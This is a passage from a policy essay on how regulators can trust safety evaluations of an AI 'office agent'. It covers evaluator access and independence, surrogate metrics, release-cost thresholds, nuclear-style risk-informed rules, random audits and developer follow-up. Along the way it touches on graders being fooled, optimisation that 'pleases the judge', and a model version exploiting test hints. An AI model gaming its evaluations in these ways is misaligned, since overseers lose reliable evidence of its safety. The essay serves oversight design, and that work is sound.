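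The office agent's release depends on the evaluation, so under this scheme its evaluator could ask for AL3. A rerun needs less access, since prompts and outputs are enough if the company also hands over the reproduction file. The deeper levels are more useful for replication, because evaluators who can see a model's internals can attack it more effectively than those who can only prompt it. But Charnock and colleagues designed the scheme for dangerous capabilities, and a test of whether an agent respects permissions may need a different mix of access. METR's work at Anthropic doesn't fit any of the three levels, because METR had a great deal of information but could not query the newest models.

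Time matters as much as access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, and the UK institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an evaluator might regrade and rerun the office agent's test, but would struggle to also write 500 good new tasks. The company also has to keep the tested version running after it ships an update, or nobody can repeat the test later.

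How far a reader can trust the result depends on more than access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe that trust. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

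A regulator that receives an AAL-1 finding on the office agent should therefore read it as "safe if the company's account is accurate". Several contributors to the proposal work for groups that do such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more auditing. Their candour about the top two levels counts in their favour, because it amounts to admitting that nobody can currently sell a guarantee against deception.

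### Who pays and who chooses

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment apart from free tokens (units of model use), which it used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should also not hold equity in a company they assess. These precautions are sensible, but an evaluator can depend on a developer in other ways.

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. One member of its Anthropic team had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Gyges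 thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

METR's published findings suggest that these ties have not silenced it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey. In November it told readers that the redactions left them relying on its judgement more than would be ideal. Gyges has a stronger case about authority, which an outside evaluator needs as well as skill, just as a bank's model reviewers do. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

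A regulator can supply some of that standing by choosing the evaluator itself. When a developer picks from five firms, each firm has a reason to be known as easy to work with. If the regulator picks the evaluator and pays it from a fee charged to every developer, the evaluator can report a harsh finding without losing its next job. Brundage and colleagues suggest related safeguards: disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between the industry and its auditors. They would also let auditors set their own metrics instead of only validating the company's.

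Few people can do this work, and many of them know one another, so applying accountancy's rules on personal ties might leave a regulator with no competent reviewers. It seems reasonable to be strict about financial ties and recent employment, and to handle friendships through disclosure and a second reviewer.

### Secrecy and the right to publish

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can help an outsider work out its size and design. An evaluator given a version of the model that refuses nothing could misuse it, and an evaluator that works for several developers could carry know-how between them. Developers can reduce these risks with temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and on-site reading rooms for documents. These measures take staff time, often in the busy weeks before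 a launch.

The argument for secrecy is fairly weak for the office agent. The reproduction file consists mostly of invented invoices, task descriptions and records of what the agent did. Giving the tasks to one evaluator under a confidentiality agreement would not spoil them for future tests, though publishing them would. METR's material was more sensitive because it concerned how Anthropic trains its models.

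Even then, withholding evidence from the public is different from withholding it from officials. In November, a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that the material could be kept unpublished and still be shown privately to the people responsible for scrutiny.

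Byrne's argument is even stronger when a regulator has to approve or block a release. Brundage and colleagues would give the public a summary or redacted version of an audit, and the full text to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. For a release decision, the regulator should always get the full text. The evaluator should be free to publish its conclusions and describe what it had to leave out. The developer could correct factual errors and propose redactions, and the regulator would decide which were justified. If the developer still won't show the regulator some evidence, the regulator should not count it in the developer's favour.

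## When is a number good enough to decide a deployment, and for how long?

Even if the office agent's developer withholds nothing and the external evaluator confirms the score, the regulator still has to decide how much weight to give the score in the release decision and when to stop relying on it. Both decisions depend on whether systems with better scores have caused less harm in the past.

### Do changes in the score predict changes in outcomes?

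Companies that run AI products face a milder version of this problem. They test each product change on a fixed set of tasks and would like to release the good changes without an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the old one. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when a company can skip the A/B test.

Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, borrows trial-level surrogacy from drug research, using past product changes in place of drug trials. Each past change is one point on a graph, showing how much it moved the test score and how much it moved the outcome the company cares about. Agreement between the grader and people doesn't show that raising the score improves the outcome, and neither does a sensible ranking of models.

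His example is an invented AI agent for customer support. The score is the share of its replies that a judge accepts as correct. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem the agent solves without passing them to a human or hearing from them again within seven days. The company picks a tolerable risk of error, such as 10%, and sorts each new change:

- ship it if there is at most a 10% chance that the outcome fails to improve
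- stop it if there is at most a 10% chance that the outcome improves
- run an A/B test in all other cases

With Schultzberg's figures, the rule works out like this for three possible changes.

| Change in score | Chance that the outcome fails to improve | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| +4 points | 4% | Ship |
| +2 points | 19% | Test further |
| −4 points | 96% | Stop |

The company would ship about 14% of its changes, stop 6% and test the other 80%.

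Noise can make a useful test look useless. In the example, true changes in the score account for 60% of the variation in true changes in the outcome, an R-squared of 0.6. But the company has only estimates of both. Real differences make up 80% of the variation in its measured score changes and 50% of the variation in its measured outcome changes, and sampling error makes up the rest. The R-squared in its records is therefore

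0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A company that knows the size of its measurement errors can correct for this, but the correction doesn't help with noise in the newest score. If the typical error in that score doubles from 1 point to 2, the gain needed to ship rises from 2.9 points to 5.2.

Bias in the grader is more dangerous, because running more tasks doesn't reduce it. In Schultzberg's example, a judge that is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise the new version's correct replies makes a real gain of 2 points look like a loss of 0.25. For the office agent, bias could easily make a worse version look safer. Suppose version 2 commits 1.0 unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks and the grader catches 90% of them, while version 3 commits 1.2 in a style less familiar to the grader, which catches only 60%. The measured rate falls from 0.90 to 0.72, although the true rate has risen by a fifth.

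Schultzberg also tried the rule on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested rival headlines on its readers. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Across 183 headline changes, both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected R-squared was only 0.02. To ship a headline, the rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent all 183 to further testing, as such a rule should when the metric is a poor predictor. This result is weak evidence about AI tests in general, because a headline can be clear without being tempting, and none of the changes was to an AI system.

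A record of past changes also has to include bad ones. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) built 80 simulated A/B tests from advertising and video data and found that early signs of user interest led to the right decision about 98% of the time. But the long-term outcome favoured shipping in 79 of the 80 cases, so a rule that shipped everything would have done just as well. If every earlier office agent was acceptable, their record can't show whether the metric would have detected an unacceptable one.

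### Why product metrics are the easy case

The support company can measure its outcome within a week, on thousands of customers, and withdraw a bad change with little lasting damage. For a rare catastrophic harm, however, every past release may have a recorded outcome of zero. If so, there is no variation for the score to predict, and R-squared is undefined. A regulator can't run an A/B test either, because that would mean giving a possibly catastrophic agent to randomly chosen clients.

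Using minor unsafe actions as the outcome would supply more data, but it would also introduce another surrogate, since an agent that rarely misuses a password might still wipe a database.

Schultzberg's rule also limits how often a change makes things worse but not how much worse, a gap it shares with Value-at-Risk. For example, a change with a 95% chance of saving clients some time and a 5% chance of wiping their databases would pass at the 10% level.

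Even for ordinary harms, the rule needs a long record of past changes, which office agents don't have. In simulations with 100 past changes, one in five versions of the rule exceeded the promised 5% error rate, and with 400, about one in 17 did.

The past changes must also be of the same kind as the next one, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. He simulated two kinds of change, one with an R-squared of 0.72 and the other with 0.02, and pooling them gave 0.27. A rule based on the pooled data was designed for a 5% error rate, but it was wrong for 10.6% of the second kind of change that it shipped. A regulator who pooled small updates to the office agent's prompt with wholesale replacements of its model could make the same mistake.

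### What would a wrong decision cost?

Any rule for release needs a tolerable risk of error, and 10% is only an example. Kaur derives the figure from the costs of the two possible mistakes. On average, release costs less than delay when

P(risky) × cost of a wrong release ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of a needless delay

If releasing a risky agent costs L times as much as delaying an acceptable one, the regulator should allow release only if the probability that the agent is risky is at most 1 ÷ (1 + L). Suppose a risky office agent would do $50 million of damage before anyone withdrew it, while delaying an acceptable one would cost its developer and clients $5 million. Then L is 10, and the highest acceptable probability is about 9%.

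How much testing that takes depends on what the regulator believed beforehand. The table uses the same two possibilities as before, with a risky agent taking 1 unsafe action in 1,000 tasks and an acceptable one taking 1 in 2,000.

| Cost of a wrong release, relative to a needless delay | Highest tolerable probability that the agent is risky | Clean tasks needed, starting from 50% | Clean tasks needed, starting from 20% |
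|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | 4,602 | 1,832 |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 9,204 | 6,433 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 13,806 | 11,035 |

Each tenfold increase in the harm from a wrong release adds only about 4,600 clean tasks to the required test, whereas a tenfold drop in the failure rates at stake multiplies the number of tasks by ten. The regulator and the company could therefore disagree widely about the harm without changing the test very much, but they need to be precise about which failure rate they want to rule out.

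With a starting probability of 50%, the company's 3,000 clean tasks would justify release only if a wrong release did no more than about 4.5 times as much harm as a needless delay. If those tasks count as 508 independent tasks because they came from 60 scenarios, the limit drops to about 1.3 times.

This calculation is useful mainly because it makes people write down how bad each mistake would be. It shouldn't decide the case alone. Clients bear most of the damage, so a developer who chose L would have a reason to set it low. For a harm that could kill many people, any figure for L is close to a guess, and the starting probability is a judgement too. The formula also allows only release or delay, although another month of testing or a small pilot may do less harm than either mistake.

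### Sole gate, supporting reason or alarm

The evidence that a regulator needs depends on the role it gives the metric.

| Role | Effect of a good score | Effect of a bad score | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole gate | Permits release | Blocks release | Changes in the score have predicted changes in harm across many comparable releases |
| One reason among several | Strengthens the case for release | Weakens the case, and may defeat it | The score's coverage and errors, and the protection that remains if it is wrong |
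| Alarm | Permits nothing | Stops release until someone finds the cause | The test catches agents known to be unsafe and seldom stops acceptable ones |

Letting a single metric decide a deployment is quick and hard to argue with, which is why companies like to decide product changes this way. No safety metric for office agents has the track record to be used alone.

An alarm needs much less evidence, because a bad result counts even if the tasks are unlike real office work. False alarms waste time, though, and the delays add up. If a regulator uses 20 independent alarms and each has a 2% chance of stopping an acceptable agent, about a third of acceptable agents will set off at least one. Developers would then press for waivers, and officials might get used to granting them.

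The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* also objects to alarms. It argues that if companies may proceed until a test shows that a model is dangerous, the public has to prove danger when the company should have to prove safety. It quotes the UK AI Security Institute's statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". The objection is sound against a system that lets a company deploy whenever no alarm goes off. It has much less force if the developer must also make a separate case for release, and an alarm can still block the release.

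### How nuclear regulators use a risk figure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a detailed method for making "risk-informed" decisions, in which a number is one reason among several. The numbers come from probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of equipment failures and human errors would cause an accident. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) explains how a power plant can use these estimates to support changing the terms of its licence.

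A plant might want to test certain valves less often, for example. It calculates how much this would raise the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core. The guide sorts the answer into ranges:

- If the increase is below 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year, the NRC will consider the change, usually without a figure for the plant's total risk.
- If the increase is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000, the plant must also show that its total risk of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per year.
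- If the increase is above 1 in 100,000, the NRC would not normally consider the change.

A similar set of limits, ten times stricter, applies to accidents that release large amounts of radioactivity before people can take shelter or leave.

Besides falling in the right range, the change must comply with existing regulations (unless the plant is asking for an exemption), keep adequate safety margins, and preserve defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that don't all depend on the same thing. The plant must then monitor the change's effects. According to the guide, no single analysis is sufficient "in and of itself", and the lines between the ranges are "intentionally blurry" because the estimates are approximate. Reviews become more intensive the closer a result is to a line.

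The NRC keeps this discretion for itself. Even where a plant may approve its own changes, it has to bring the case to the agency when its figures exceed the limits. That seems a good model for AI. The office agent's developer could make small updates on its own while the measured rate stayed strictly within the limit, but only the regulator could decide that a rate slightly over it was tolerable.

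Defence in depth partly guards against failures that nobody foresaw and no calculation includes. Under the NRC's approach, a good score could support slightly relaxing one of the office agent's layers, such as human approval for mass deletions, but not removing them all.

The comparison makes AI metrics look more reliable than they are in one respect. A nuclear risk assessment combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, and engineers can trace how those failures interact. The 0 in 3,000 result has no such model behind it, so a regulator should rely on it less than the NRC relies on its figures. Blurry limits also work only if the staff who interpret them are skilled and hard to pressure. In September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules that would rely more on risk-informed methods (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The proposal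 also aims to cut outdated requirements and speed up deployment, so it will test how well the approach works when the government wants faster approvals.

### Provisional acceptance

If the score is promising but unproven, the regulator can accept it for a limited release with a fixed end date. For example, a developer might release an agent for six months, without access to payments, to a few clients who together give it 10,000 tasks a day. If the agent's true rate is 1 unsafe action in 1,000 tasks, it will take about 1,800 unsafe actions over the six months. At a million tasks a day, it would take about 180,000.

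When the six months are up, permission should lapse unless the developer has supplied the agreed evidence from real use. An automatic end date gives the developer a reason to gather that evidence quickly and avoids the slow withdrawals seen with accelerated approval of drugs. Clients need warning so that they aren't left without a tool they depend on. The regulator also needs enough staff to review the evidence on time.

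Some changes should end the acceptance early, including retraining, new tools or memory, weaker safeguards, a new type of client, and a change to the grader. New tools matter because a model that behaves well without them may not behave well with them.

The developer can reuse some evidence from earlier versions. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support licence applications with test data from reactors built for government demonstration programmes. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must identify every difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements. Similarly, if version 3 of the office agent is version 2 with access to payments, the developer could reuse its evidence about the grader, but would need new tasks on payments and a check that the new tool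 hasn't changed how the agent handles files.

### Random audits

A metric can stop working without anyone noticing. Once good scores let agents skip further testing, the regulator runs extra tests only on doubtful agents and learns little about whether good scores still indicate safety.

Schultzberg simulated this for the support company. Halfway through, the largest gains in score began to go with worse outcomes, as they might if developers had learned to please the judge. The company went on shipping about 19 of every 150 proposed changes. About 31% of those were harmful, three times the promised 10%. A monitor that used only the changes still going to A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. (It had raised a false alarm in 4.7% of runs before anything went wrong.)

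The remedy was to randomly pick 40% of the changes that the rule would have shipped untested and A/B test them as they went out. This exposed the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds of changes, and reduced the number of harmful changes shipped after the break from 59 to 23 per run. Random selection is essential because a developer who can predict which releases the regulator will check can take more care with those.

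The 40% comes from one simulation, and Schultzberg does not settle which rate is best. At a lower rate, finding the same problem would take longer. A regulator that approves five office agents a year has too few to sample, so it should audit every agent, using a random sample of its real tasks.

### Do developers act on bad findings?

An audit helps only if somebody acts on the result. The best evidence on whether companies do comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports on leading models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. They judged that 179 of these findings pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly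 documented and attributed to the finding. Such a response could be a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, for example.

Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, or credited the fix to their own work, so they probably did nothing in fewer than 86% of cases. But a regulator can't rely on fixes that nobody can see. The study also counts responses of any kind, and a safeguard added months later doesn't show that a finding affected the decision to release. Governments did little better. Of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented influence on policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

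Outside findings are also a minority of the evidence available to developers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Developers had funded some of the outside evaluators that assessed their models.

Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up like those used for food, drugs and transport. For the office agent, the acceptance could state that a confirmed unsafe deletion suspends the agent's permission to delete files until an evaluator has checked the fix. The developer would find the suspension much harder to dispute because it would have agreed to this condition before anyone knew the result.

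### Do models change too fast for any of this?

Developers can object that a metric will be out of date before anyone finishes validating it. Bone density took twelve years to qualify, and the first AI tool to read liver biopsies took five. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and one of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 15 weeks later. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) suit a technology that changes this fast. A finding about one version can also fail to hold for the next. For example, Fable 5.1's indifference to test hints did not carry over to Fable 5.2.

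This is a strong argument against using a metric as the sole gate, because the record of past releases that a gate requires may never catch up with the models. It is a weaker argument against the other two roles. A method for writing tasks, a way of measuring the grader's errors and a set of deliberately unsafe agents can all be reused for the next version with some updating. The evidence linking a given score to a given amount of real harm goes out of date fastest.

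A badly written rule can also fail when a company releases models often. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a warning threshold that a company crosses when its models improve at least five times as fast as a baseline, measured between two successive models released at least three months apart. A company that released a model every two months could never cross this threshold, however fast its models improved. The proposal therefore includes a second version, which compares each model with one released at least three months earlier.

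The office agent needs the same protection. If each of ten updates raises its rate of unsafe actions by 5%, no single comparison with the previous version is likely to reveal a problem, but the rate ends up 63% higher. The developer should compare every update with the last version that went through full validation. The NRC likewise expects plant operators to track the cumulative effect of small changes.

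Developers also have some choice over how often they release. If validation takes three months and a developer wants to release a new agent every two months, the regulator can require tighter limits on what the agent may do instead of trusting an unvalidated score, much as bank regulators apply their own formula when a bank's model fails. The exception is an update that fixes a serious flaw, since delaying it leaves clients exposed to a known danger. A regulator could allow such an update immediately for 30 days, if it adds no new tools or permissions, and run the full tests while clients use it.
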